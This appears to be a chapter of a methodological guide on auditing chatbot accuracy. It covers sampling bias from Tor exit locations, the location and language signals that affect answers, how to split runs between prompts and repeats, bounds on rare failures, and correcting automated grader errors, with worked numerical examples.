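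Both provisions apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. YouTube has been on the list since 2023, so a researcher repeating Allgaier's study could apply for data about its search results. Google Search and Bing are also on the list, so the law probably covers the AI answers inside them.

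The law applies less clearly to standalone chatbots. It defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, which does not fit a private conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. A right of access also requires the Commission to designate the service, and at the end of 2025 it was still assessing ChatGPT. An auditor should check the Commission's public list before planning a study around Article 40.

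For a designated chatbot, Article 40(12) would add little, since the answers users receive are not public. Article 40(4) could be far more useful, because it might require a company to provide error rates for a sample of real conversations, or the share of answers that come from each model, subject to privacy rules. The auditor could then weight a clean sample much more accurately, or even replace it.

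Researchers would still have to check such data against the interface. Wang and colleagues say that data supplied by a company may not match what users see, citing an audit of the research APIs that Meta and TikTok offer under Article 40(12).

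## Choosing locations and languages

An auditor who uses the interface must also choose where to connect from. Allgaier left this choice to Tor, which gives each run the location of one exit relay. Many runs together cover a mix of locations, weighted by relay capacity rather than by the number of users in each country.

### Where Tor connections leave the network

The table shows some figures for October 17, 2026 from nothingtohide.nl, which republishes the Tor Project's data on relays. A country's exit share is its part of the total weight of exit relays, which is roughly the chance that a connection leaves Tor there.

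| Country | Exit share | Exit relays |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 30.8% | 618 |
| Germany | 23.7% | 340 |
| United States | 16.0% | 1,028 |
| Sweden | 8.9% | 209 |
| Austria | 6.0% | 123 |
| France | 3.2% | 67 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2% | 8 |
| Japan | under 0.01% | 2 |
| Brazil | under 0.01% | 1 |
| India | under 0.01% | 1 |
| Nigeria | 0% | 0 |

The first five countries account for 85% of exits. The Netherlands alone has 31%, with about 0.2% of the world's population.

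Tor's exit locations clearly don't match where chatbot users live, even though public figures on each chatbot's users by country are hard to find. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described India as the company's second-largest market, but Tor almost never gives anyone an Indian address. The ChatGPT users who donated conversations to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which together had two exit relays.

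An invented example shows what this can do to an estimate. Region A has 90% of Tor's exits but only 40% of a chatbot's users, and 5% of the answers there contain an error. Region B has 10% of the exits and 60% of the users, and its error rate is 20%. If all users ask equally often, the two figures are:

- Tor sample: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
- Users: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

The Tor audit would miss more than half of the errors. This happens only because the error rates differ between the regions. If both regions had an error rate of 10%, the auditor would measure 10% with any mix of exits.

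An auditor who records the exit country of every run can correct part of this afterwards by calculating a separate error rate for each region and weighting each rate by the region's number of users. This would give the right answer in the example, but with real exit shares it would fail for most of the world. An audit with 1,000 independent Tor connections would include one or two from the United Kingdom on average, and about one audit in five would include none. The auditor would get no answers from Nigeria, however many connections they made.

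The mix of exits can also change between two audits. Wang and Cho's *Who Carries Tor?* reports that one Dutch organisation, Hart voor Internetvrijheid, went from fewer than 20 exit relays to more than 300 between 2023 and 2024. If new relays in region B reduced region A's share of exits from 90% to 70%, repeating the invented audit would give an error rate of 9.5% instead of 6.5%, even though the chatbot had not changed.

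### Services that turn Tor away

The current list of Tor's exit relays is public, so a website can easily recognise Tor visitors and refuse them. Khattak and colleagues requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every exit relay and found that at least 3.67% of the sites blocked Tor. Some had targeted Tor deliberately, while others had automatic defences that responded to abuse from an exit relay by blocking everyone who used it. The count covers only blocks on the home page, so it would miss a site that let visitors in and then rejected what they typed.

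Tor visitors also meet more obstacles on sites that do admit them. In April 2019, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2019), in *The Blind Men and the Internet*, visited 5,000 popular websites at the same moments from a university, a home, a commercial data centre and Tor. About 12% of the pages they loaded through Tor contained a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, compared with about 8% on the other connections. Tor also had the most failed visits, with 30% of all failures. The data centre had 20%, from the same number of attempts. (The home connection came close to Tor, at 29%, but its slower equipment probably explains much of that.)

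These figures describe websites in general and are older than ChatGPT, so they can't serve as a chatbot's blocking rate. There is little documentation on blocking by chatbots. OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* explains that Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, may block a visitor who uses a VPN or whose address comes from a "high-risk area". An address can therefore be enough to keep someone out of ChatGPT before they ask anything, but the page does not mention Tor or give any figures for how often such blocks happen.

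If the auditor simply drops the blocked runs, the sample shifts towards places where blocking is rare. Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot plans 1,000 runs in proportion to users, with 400 in region A and 600 in region B. The service blocks 5% of the runs in A and half of those in B, which leaves 380 and 300. The error rate among the remaining answers is

(380 × 5% + 300 × 20%) / 680 ≈ 11.6%,

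instead of 14%. Retrying until a connection works causes a similar problem, because all the answers then come from addresses that the service accepts. If the auditor keeps each region's weight fixed at its share of users, the estimate returns to 14%, provided that the blocked connections in a region would have received the same kind of answers as the others.

Blocks aimed at Tor rarely affect ordinary users, unlike refusals by the chatbot. The auditor should therefore report the blocks in each country separately from refusals, then collect the missing answers over a connection that the service accepts.

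### How much location changes a YouTube search

*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) compared YouTube search results in the United States and South Africa. For ten days in early 2023, simulated users in three cities in each country ran 48 English queries linked to COVID-19 misinformation. Each city had two identical users who searched at the same time. Any difference between their results had to be noise, so the researchers could check whether results from two cities differed by more than this noise.

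The researchers gave each page of results a score from −1, if every video opposed misinformation, to +1, if every video supported it, with more weight for videos nearer the top. Under YouTube's default ranking, the first ten results averaged −0.21 in South Africa and −0.26 in the United States. This difference is small, about what would result from replacing one opposing video with a supporting one on every fourth page. The researchers call it a large effect, but their measure reflects how consistent the difference was rather than its size. The direction also varied. American users got slightly worse results than South African users when they sorted videos by rating and when they searched for topics about the spread of the virus.

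The study's best-known figure for location, 18%, comes from a preliminary test that the researchers designed to produce a difference. They picked 18 of its 23 queries, such as "hospital", "places nearby" and "news near me", because they expected the results to depend on location. The other five came from their list of COVID-19 queries. In July 2022 they ran all 23 from Seattle and Cape Town, and reported that 18% of the results differed between the cities after allowing for noise.

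Even for those queries, 18% overstates how many videos changed. The researchers measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of videos two lists share by the number of distinct videos across both. If the twins' lists had matched perfectly, a drop of 0.18 would have left an index of 0.82 between the cities. Two lists of equal length with that index share about 90% of their videos. For a search like "climate change", which has no obvious local answer, the difference could well be even smaller.

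A second test showed that YouTube used visitors' IP addresses to locate them. The researchers placed simulated users in Cape Town, Paris and northern California and made all their browsers report the same GPS position in Paris. The results still differed by more than the noise.

### What tells a chatbot where the user is

Location can affect a chatbot's answer in several ways, and an auditor should keep four signals apart:

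- **Internet address.** The product can look up the country that belongs to the address, then use it to choose local web results, apply rules for that country or tell the model where the user is.
- **Stated location.** This is any text that the model receives about the user's whereabouts. The user may have written it, or the company may have added it to the hidden instructions.
- **Account country.** The company may have a country on record for the account, for example from a billing address.
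- **Prompt language.** The model may guess the country from the language of the question.

For many users, language, IP address and account don't all point to the same country. A Turkish speaker in Berlin may write in Turkish from a German IP address, with an account opened in Türkiye. Tor changes only the IP address. If an auditor writes in English through an exit relay in Germany, they are sampling answers for English speakers in Germany.

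#### Stated location

*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tests what happens when a model is given the user's country but the question has nothing to do with it. Col and Chan gave five models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor involving time, and repeated each request for 193 countries. With Kiribati as the user's location, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati. Without a stated location, the models mentioned the country in question in at most 0.04% of answers. With a location in the system prompt, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model.

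Claude named the country in 16.0% of answers when the location came in a block of text before the user's request, about four times as often as when it came in the system prompt. An auditor who writes "I live in Portugal" into the prompt may therefore get different answers than a Portuguese user whose location the company supplies in hidden text. In all five models, the effect of giving a location was strongest for countries in Oceania and weakest or second weakest for those in Asia, so results for Australia would be a poor guide to results for India.

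Mentioning the user's country is not an error and is often helpful. The study looked only for explicit place names, so it would miss an answer that assumed local prices or customs without naming the country. Col and Chan wrote the locations into the text themselves, so their results show that the models respond to a location if the product passes one on, but not what a chatbot does with an internet address. A program that sends only the question through the API would not trigger this effect.

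#### Prompt language

When a model hasn't been told where the user is, the language of the question can determine which country's rules it describes. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They gave these to seven models in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions, and a bilingual reader labelled the country each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

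When told to give a single best answer, the models described US rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Without added instructions, the figures were about 24% and 51%. Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. Models from American and Chinese companies all leaned in the same direction.

The instruction to give one answer tripled the share of US answers in English but hardly changed the share of Chinese answers in Chinese. The figures without it are a better guide to what users receive, since few users demand a single answer. The prompts were also bare phrases, and the models had no address or account to draw on. In real use, the user might mention a city or the product might supply the country.

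Even so, the result suggests that audits can miss errors if they test each country only in its main language. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance may get an answer about China. An auditor who tests only German in Germany and Chinese in China would never see that error, and would probably rate both sets of answers as correct.

#### Election answers from five countries

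Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, combined local addresses with local languages. Before the European Parliament election of June 2024, they asked ChatGPT and Copilot neutral questions, such as which parties were best, for Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. ChatGPT mentioned radical-right parties more often than expected from their polls or earlier results, though not more often than the news media did. Both chatbots refused some questions, at rates that varied substantially by country.

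The study's design can't show that location affects chatbots. The researchers collected about 45% of the European chatbot answers by hand, through one residential address in each country. The rest came through the API, where only the language of the prompt indicated the country. Refusal rates also differed between the API answers and those collected by hand. A difference between Poland and Portugal could therefore come from the address, the language or the proportion of answers collected each way.

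Germany and Austria share a language, so comparing them could separate the effect of location from the effect of language, but the sample is too small. The researchers collected 128 chatbot answers for the whole European part of the study, or about six hand-collected answers for each chatbot in each country if they spread them evenly.

#### Separating the signals

A small pilot can show which signals matter for a given subject. The auditor changes one signal at a time and keeps the others the same, as in these comparisons:

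| Signal | First set of runs | Second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Berlin, in German | Vienna, in German |
| Prompt language | Berlin, in German | Berlin, in Turkish |
| Stated location | Berlin, no location in the prompt | Berlin, with "I live in Austria" in the prompt |
| Account country | Berlin, account from a resident of Germany | Berlin, account from a resident of Austria |

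To allow for chance, the auditor can use twin users, as the YouTube study did, and run a second, identical set in Berlin. If the answers from Vienna differ from those from Berlin by no more than the two Berlin sets differ from each other, there is no evidence that the address matters for those prompts. But with only a few runs, the pilot could easily miss a real effect.

### Testers in many countries

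*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, avoided rented connections by relying on people who worked in the countries concerned. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW (2025), they asked common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, and collected about 3,000 answers. Journalists then reviewed the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

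Broadcasters found significant problems in 45% of the answers they reviewed, and problems with sources in 31%. The EBU (2025) concluded in its press release that the problem was not tied to any language, market or assistant. This means the problems turned up everywhere, but not necessarily equally often. The 45% is a share of the answers tested, so each country counts according to how many answers its broadcasters reviewed. A country with few chatbot users could count as much as one with many.

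The full report notes improvements since an earlier BBC study, but the EBU warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

Local journalists can write the question as people in their country would, and they can recognise an answer that is correct in another country but wrong in theirs. A reviewer in London might easily accept a fluent Polish answer about voting that was based on last year's rules. But reviewers in different countries may judge the same kind of mistake differently, so a gap between two countries' results may partly reflect the reviewers. The auditor can check this by having several reviewers grade the same translated answers.

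### A country-weighted design

For a chatbot audit, the auditor can replace Tor's random exits with countries chosen in advance:

1. **Fix the countries.** The choice depends on the claim. Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examines which news sources ten AI systems show to people in Hungary, so it needs no other country. A claim about users worldwide needs the countries with the most users, plus a random selection of the others.
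2. **Divide each country by language.** Every combination of country and language with a substantial number of users becomes a group, such as Turkish in Germany.
3. **Find a local connection.** The best choice is a tester who lives in the country and follows the checklist for clean sessions on an ordinary home connection.
4. **Adapt the prompts and the marking.** A question about voter registration needs a different correct answer in each country, and someone who knows the local rules should write it.
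5. **Collect the answers in the same period** in every group, and log blocked runs by group.
6. **Weight each group by its share of users,** or by its share of answers if the target quantity is an average over answers.

If the auditor can't find a tester in a country, a rented connection there may be enough, provided the chatbot company permits it. The auditor still has to check that the connection is actually in that country. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) tested connections from four VPN companies in 14 countries. They looked up the registered location of each address, then timed signals from a computer in the same city to see whether the server could be there. Of 221 addresses, 48 failed one of these checks.

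Different VPN companies also led to different servers for the same websites, even within one country. The researchers studied server locations, not the text of answers, so the choice of VPN company may not affect a chatbot's answers. The finding is still a reason to use more than one provider, or to compare a few answers with those of a local tester.

Rented connections are also scarce in many of the places that Tor misses. Jung and colleagues found that Amazon's cloud service had only one site in Africa, in Cape Town, and that most proxy companies were too expensive or did not cover the South African cities they needed. Damião and colleagues had to add a second supplier because the first covered few Republican-leaning US counties. An auditor who picks countries by the available connections would still under-sample such places, though less than the Tor audits did.

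The auditor calculates the estimate in the same way as for groups of prompts, with each group's share of users as its weight. Here is an invented example with two countries:

| Group | Share of users | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1, main language | 50% | 6% |
| Country 1, minority language | 10% | 15% |
| Country 2, main language | 40% | 12% |

The weighted estimate is 3.0% + 1.5% + 4.8% = 9.3%. Leaving out the minority language would lower it only slightly, to about 8.7%, but the audit would miss the group that got the worst answers.

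Surveys are one source for the weights. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because countries differ in size, the percentage of adults who use a chatbot has to be multiplied by the adult population to give a country's weight. If 60% of 5 million adults use a chatbot in one country and 30% of 50 million in another, the first has 3 million users and the second 15 million, so the second should count five times as much.

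An auditor cannot test every country, and a survey of nine countries cannot supply weights for the whole world, but the auditor can still estimate how much the untested countries could change the overall error rate. Suppose the tested countries have 70% of the users and an error rate of 10%. If the rate in the remaining countries could plausibly be between 5% and 25%, the overall rate is between 8.5% and 14.5%. To narrow that range, the auditor would have to test more countries, because extra runs in the first ones would provide no information about the rest.

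## How many prompts, how many repeats, and when

An auditor with time for 500 runs could send 500 prompts once each, or 100 prompts five times each. Allgaier needed three searches per term to tell whether YouTube's results were fairly stable, because each search showed him the whole first page. One run of a chatbot, by contrast, shows only one of the many answers it could have given.

### What to compare between runs

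Generated text almost never repeats word for word. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above some search results, comparing 17,867 pairs of identical searches made on different dates. In 95.92% of the pairs, Google showed a summary either both times or neither time. When it showed one both times, the two texts were identical in only 0.06% of cases.

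A text-overlap rule would have rejected nearly all of these summaries, although the researchers were counting whether a summary appeared, which rarely changed. Even when the auditor compares codes instead of text, high agreement can be misleading. Google showed a summary for 13.7% of all searches in the study, so two unrelated searches would agree on whether one appeared about 76% of the time.

Some chatbot answers contain lists, which are easier to compare. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in. They sent 200 prompts that call for a list, 50 times to each product from each of two countries. Pairs of answers to the same prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.60. Lists of equal length with that index share 75% of their items, so a typical pair would fail Allgaier's 80% rule. The first item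 differed in 32% of pairs. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's traditional results changed less between runs than the sources behind its AI answers.

Similar meaning doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) tested the two models on 15 bird flu questions, asking each question 30 times in its original form and in five rephrasings. Software that compares the meaning of texts rated the answers as highly consistent. But two answers with nearly the same overall meaning can give different figures for a safe cooking temperature, and a chatbot can give the same wrong figure every time.

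Three runs can easily miss a rare failure. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a prompt in 2% of runs, the chance that three independent runs all miss it is 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 94%.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next one at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how one different token early on can lead to a different search query or action later. A developer who controls the model, its input and the random-number generator can often reproduce a run exactly, but a user of a chatbot app controls only the prompt.

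Developers can set the randomness to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where no token is clearly the most probable.

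Web search usually adds more variation, because the chatbot may write a different query or find different pages. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) measured how often repeated runs gave inconsistent answers. On a test of social bias, web search raised the rate in the chat app from 14.7% to 21.2%. On a safety test, it lowered the rate in the app from 12.3% to 8.4%, but doubled the rate through the API.

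*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, while the answers remained similar in language. An auditor who counts citations may therefore need more runs than one who counts errors. Answers can also vary when the sources are the same. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored the similarity of lists from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top items. ChatGPT's lists averaged 0.73 overall, and 0.82 when two runs had used the same search query and cited the same websites.

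Routing can also send two runs of a prompt to different versions of a model. An auditor who wants to know what users receive should leave all these sources of variation in place, because they affect users too.

### More prompts or more repeats

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that an answer to prompt *i* contains an error. An estimate of the average error rate can be off because the auditor drew unusually easy or hard prompts, or because the runs of those prompts happened to produce unusually few or many errors.

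The between-prompt variance, *V*<sub>between</sub>, measures how much *p<sub>i</sub>* differs from prompt to prompt. For a single prompt, the variance from run to run is *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), because each answer either contains an error or doesn't. The within-prompt variance, *V*<sub>within</sub>, is the average of this run-to-run variance over all prompts.

If the auditor runs one prompt *K* times and takes the average, the within-prompt variance is divided by *K*. The between-prompt variance stays the same, since repeating a hard prompt doesn't make it easier. The variance of one prompt's average is therefore *V*<sub>between</sub> + *V*<sub>within</sub> / *K*. Averaging over *N* prompts drawn independently divides the whole sum by *N*:

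Variance of the estimate = *V*<sub>between</sub> / *N* + *V*<sub>within</sub> / (*N* × *K*).

The total number of runs is *N* × *K*. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

Suppose the between-prompt variance is 0.09 and the within-prompt variance is 0.07. These figures fit an error rate of 20%, because for yes-or-no codes the two variances add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The auditor can divide 500 runs in several ways:

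| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 250 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

With 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.09/100 + 0.07/500), or 3.2 points. With 500 prompts, it is √(0.09/500 + 0.07/500), or 1.8 points. Repeating the same 100 prompts, however many times, would not bring the standard error below 3.0 points. For a fixed number of runs, one run per prompt gives the most precise average if prompts differ in difficulty.

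*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Running every question four times halves the variance. Using four times as many questions, which takes the same number of runs, would cut it by three quarters.

Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. An auditor who made this mistake with 100 prompts and five repeats would report a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 3.2.

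The auditor can estimate both variances by running every prompt twice in a pilot. Two runs of prompt *i* disagree with probability 2*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), so the within-prompt variance is half the share of pairs that disagree. Subtracting the within-prompt variance from the total variance gives the between-prompt variance.

Wang and colleagues, for example, found that when GPT 5.3 Instant answered questions about popular misconceptions in ChatGPT, 19.7% of its answers were wrong and two runs of the same prompt disagreed 8.6% of the time. This gives a variance of 0.043 within prompts and 0.115 between them. On a test of common sense, GPT 5.4 Thinking was wrong 25% of the time and two runs disagreed 22.5% of the time, which gives 0.113 within prompts and 0.075 between them. Even in the second case, 500 prompts with one run each would have a standard error of 1.9 points, compared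 with 3.1 points for 100 prompts with five runs each.

The pilot should use the same kind of prompts as the audit. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that prompts they wrote themselves got more stable answers than prompts from public collections. A pilot with the auditor's own prompts could therefore make the chatbot's answers look more stable than they are for users.

If the auditor divides the prompts into weighted groups, the variance of the estimate is found by multiplying each group's variance by the square of its weight and adding the results. In the invented vaccine audit, 25 prompts from each of four groups gave a weighted error rate of 7.9%. With one run per prompt, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the 95% range is roughly 2% to 14%. With 125 prompts per group, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points.

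### When repeats are needed

To make a claim about a particular question, an auditor has to ask that question repeatedly. If 10 of 50 answers about the date of an election are wrong, the error rate for that prompt is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Testing other prompts doesn't reduce this margin.

The number of runs needed to find the most common answer depends on its lead over the second most common. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested this for the first item in each list. In about seven of ten combinations of prompt, product and country, the most common first item led the next by at least 40 percentage points, and eight runs almost always identified it. Where the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%. In such close cases, reporting how often each answer comes first is better than naming a winner.

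Repeats are also useful when the auditor has run out of prompts, for example because a set of donated chats contains only 40 questions about a rare disease. Comparisons between two systems often have this problem because they use a fixed test. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) describes a programming test with 164 questions. If two models each get about half right, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, because both face the same hard questions. Also averaging several runs of each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

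Comparisons based on single runs can easily mistake chance for a real difference. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had models generate uses for plastic bottles. Variation between runs with the same model and prompt made up 10.56% to 33.70% of the total variance (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*).

To calculate a margin of error for such a comparison, an auditor can resample the collected data many times and measure how much the result changes. Each draw should take a whole prompt with all its runs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which uses eight answers from each of four models to 200 prompts, adds that all the models' answers to a prompt have to stay together. Otherwise the calculation ignores the fact that the same prompts are hard for the different models.

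### Rare failures

An audit that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no failure is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*.

The approximation works when *n* is large. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.1%. After three runs, it is 63%. Even 0.1% can matter for a popular product. If users receive ten million answers on a subject each month, 10,000 of them could be failures.

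The bound is much weaker if the runs come in clusters. Suppose the auditor sent 100 prompts 30 times each, using ten accounts over five days. If a failure depends entirely on the prompt, so that some prompts always produce it and others never do, the 30 repeats add no information, and the auditor has in effect tested only 100 cases. The same applies if failures depend on the account or the day.

| What failures depend on | Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper bound |
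|---|---|---|
| Chance in each run | 3,000 runs | 0.1% of answers |
| The prompt | 100 prompts | 3% of prompts |
| The account | 10 accounts | 26% of accounts |
| The day | 5 days | 45% of days |

Most failures probably depend partly on the prompt and partly on chance. If each prompt gets *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, then *n* runs contain about as much information as

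*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. With 30 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 770, and the upper bound rises to about 0.4%.

The correlation can be much higher. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between chatbots and users with mental-health problems, three times for each pairing of a user profile and a chatbot. The risk scores of the three conversations had a correlation of 0.75. If failures clustered that strongly in the invented audit, the 3,000 runs would give only as much information as about 130 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2%. To bring that bound close to 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,000 different prompts, spread over many accounts and days.

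### When to collect the answers

Companies can change a chatbot at any time, and the web pages it searches change too. If the auditor sends all the health prompts on Monday and all the voting prompts on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a difference between the topics. Sending the prompts in random order prevents this. Comparisons between products or countries need simultaneous runs for the same reason. Repeats of a prompt should run on different days, because two runs a minute apart are more likely to share a model version and a set of search results.

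In some tests, the exact time of asking made little difference. Wang and colleagues found that the hour of day explained at most 0.11% of the variance in correctness for any system, and the day of the week at most 0.04%. But they avoided web search and asked questions with fixed answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found no drift, though they collected all their answers in less than three days.

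Answers to questions about current events depend more on the date. In Xu and colleagues' data, the pages cited by two summaries for the same search on different dates had an average Jaccard index of 0.157. If both summaries cited the same number of pages, about 27% of each one's pages would also appear in the other. An audit of news answers from a single day would therefore mostly reflect that day's news.

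To detect updates, the auditor can repeat a fixed set of prompts, for example every week. Using the same prompts removes the between-prompt variance from the comparison, as long as the update doesn't change which prompts are hard. With the variances from the earlier example and 500 prompts run once a week, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of √(2 × 0.07/500), or 1.7 points. With 500 new prompts each week, it would be √(2 × 0.16/500), or 2.5 points.

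An average can hide a large change if some answers get better and others get worse. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a collection of web pages, before and after enlarging the collection. Accuracy on 400 questions fell by only 1.5 percentage points. But two answers to the same question differed in meaning 10.25 points more often when they came from different collections than when they came from repeated runs on the same one.

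An auditor can use this method by running each prompt twice a week. If two runs in the same week disagree 8% of the time, and runs from different weeks disagree 13% of the time, the extra 5 percentage points suggest that the system or its sources changed. Ning knew what had changed, but an outside auditor usually can't tell whether it was the model, the hidden instructions or the web.

A published set of prompts may become less useful over time. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that companies can tune their models to fixed test questions, even without intending to. Auditors can check for this by keeping some prompts private. Every published result should include its collection dates. If the fixed set shows a sudden change during an audit, the auditor should report the answers from before and after the change separately.

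### Errors in coding the answers

Nobody can read tens of thousands of answers cheaply, so auditors often have a language model code them. Its mistakes add a bias that more runs can't remove. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the answers that contain an error, but also flags 5% of the correct ones. If 10% of answers contain an error, the grader will report

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5%.

If only 1% of answers contain an error, the grader will report about 5.9%, and 85% of the answers it flags will contain no error. When failures are rare, a person should check every flagged answer. A grader that misses failures also raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 independent runs with nothing flagged give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

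To correct the estimate, the auditor needs human codes for a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose the grader flags 270 of 2,000 answers, or 13.5%. Human coders find that 67 of 100 flagged answers contain an error, and so do 2 of 200 unflagged ones. The corrected rate is

0.135 × 67% + 0.865 × 1% ≈ 9.9%.

The limited number of human checks adds a margin of error of about 1.7 points, on top of the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the variation between runs.

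Checking only the flagged answers would miss the errors that the grader overlooked. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one of the researchers reviewed 1,280 answers and agreed with the automated coding on 98.7% of them. But on eight of the nine benchmarks, the review covered only answers that the software had marked as wrong or unreadable, so it could not find wrong answers marked as correct. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, so the software only had to recognise which option the chatbot had picked.

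Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had two people check a sample of 180 lists that a model had extracted from the answers. Neither found a mistake in any first item. By the formula for rare failures, up to about 1.7% of first items could still be wrong. The checkers agreed on 178 of the 180 complete lists, but their Cohen's kappa was 0 because one had marked every list as correct. When nearly all answers belong in one category, an auditor should publish the counts as well as kappa.

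Coding is harder when it requires judgement. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared a model's ratings of concerning behaviour with those of 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49 between the model and a clinician and 0.41 between two clinicians, so the model matched a clinician about as well as another clinician did, but neither matched closely. Two different models had a much higher correlation, 0.91, although this was for ratings of whole conversations instead of single exchanges. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. For such judgements, several people should code each answer in the human sample without seeing the model's coding or the chatbot's name.

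The company behind the grader may update it too, which could look like a change in the chatbot. An auditor who compares results from June and December should use the same version of the grader to code both sets of answers. If the June version is no longer available, the auditor can recode the saved June answers with the new version.

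## Checking the clean sample against real users

A clean sample contains no answers that depend on a user's history, even if it has the right mix of prompts, products and countries and enough runs to make chance unimportant. To find out how much this matters, an auditor has to compare clean answers with the answers given to users with real histories.

### YouTube with and without a history

For *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra recruited 99 YouTube users in the United States, 94 of whom took part for all nine days. Each installed a browser extension that opened YouTube in two windows every day, one logged in as usual and the other incognito, without the participant's account or cookies. The extension entered the same 88 queries about the 2020 presidential election in both.

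The two windows showed the same or nearly the same search results, whether the participants were Democrats, Republicans or independents. The researchers measured personalisation as 1 minus the Jaccard index, so 0 means both windows listed the same videos. The paper gives the scores only in graphs, without an exact average. Before the study, 34% of participants had said that YouTube personalises search results to a great extent.

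The extension also played 45 election videos and, after each one, followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion five times in a row. A participant's history greatly changed which videos came up in these chains, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two windows in how much election misinformation the chains contained. The same could happen with a chatbot, so an auditor can't conclude that error rates differ just because users' answers look very different from the clean ones.

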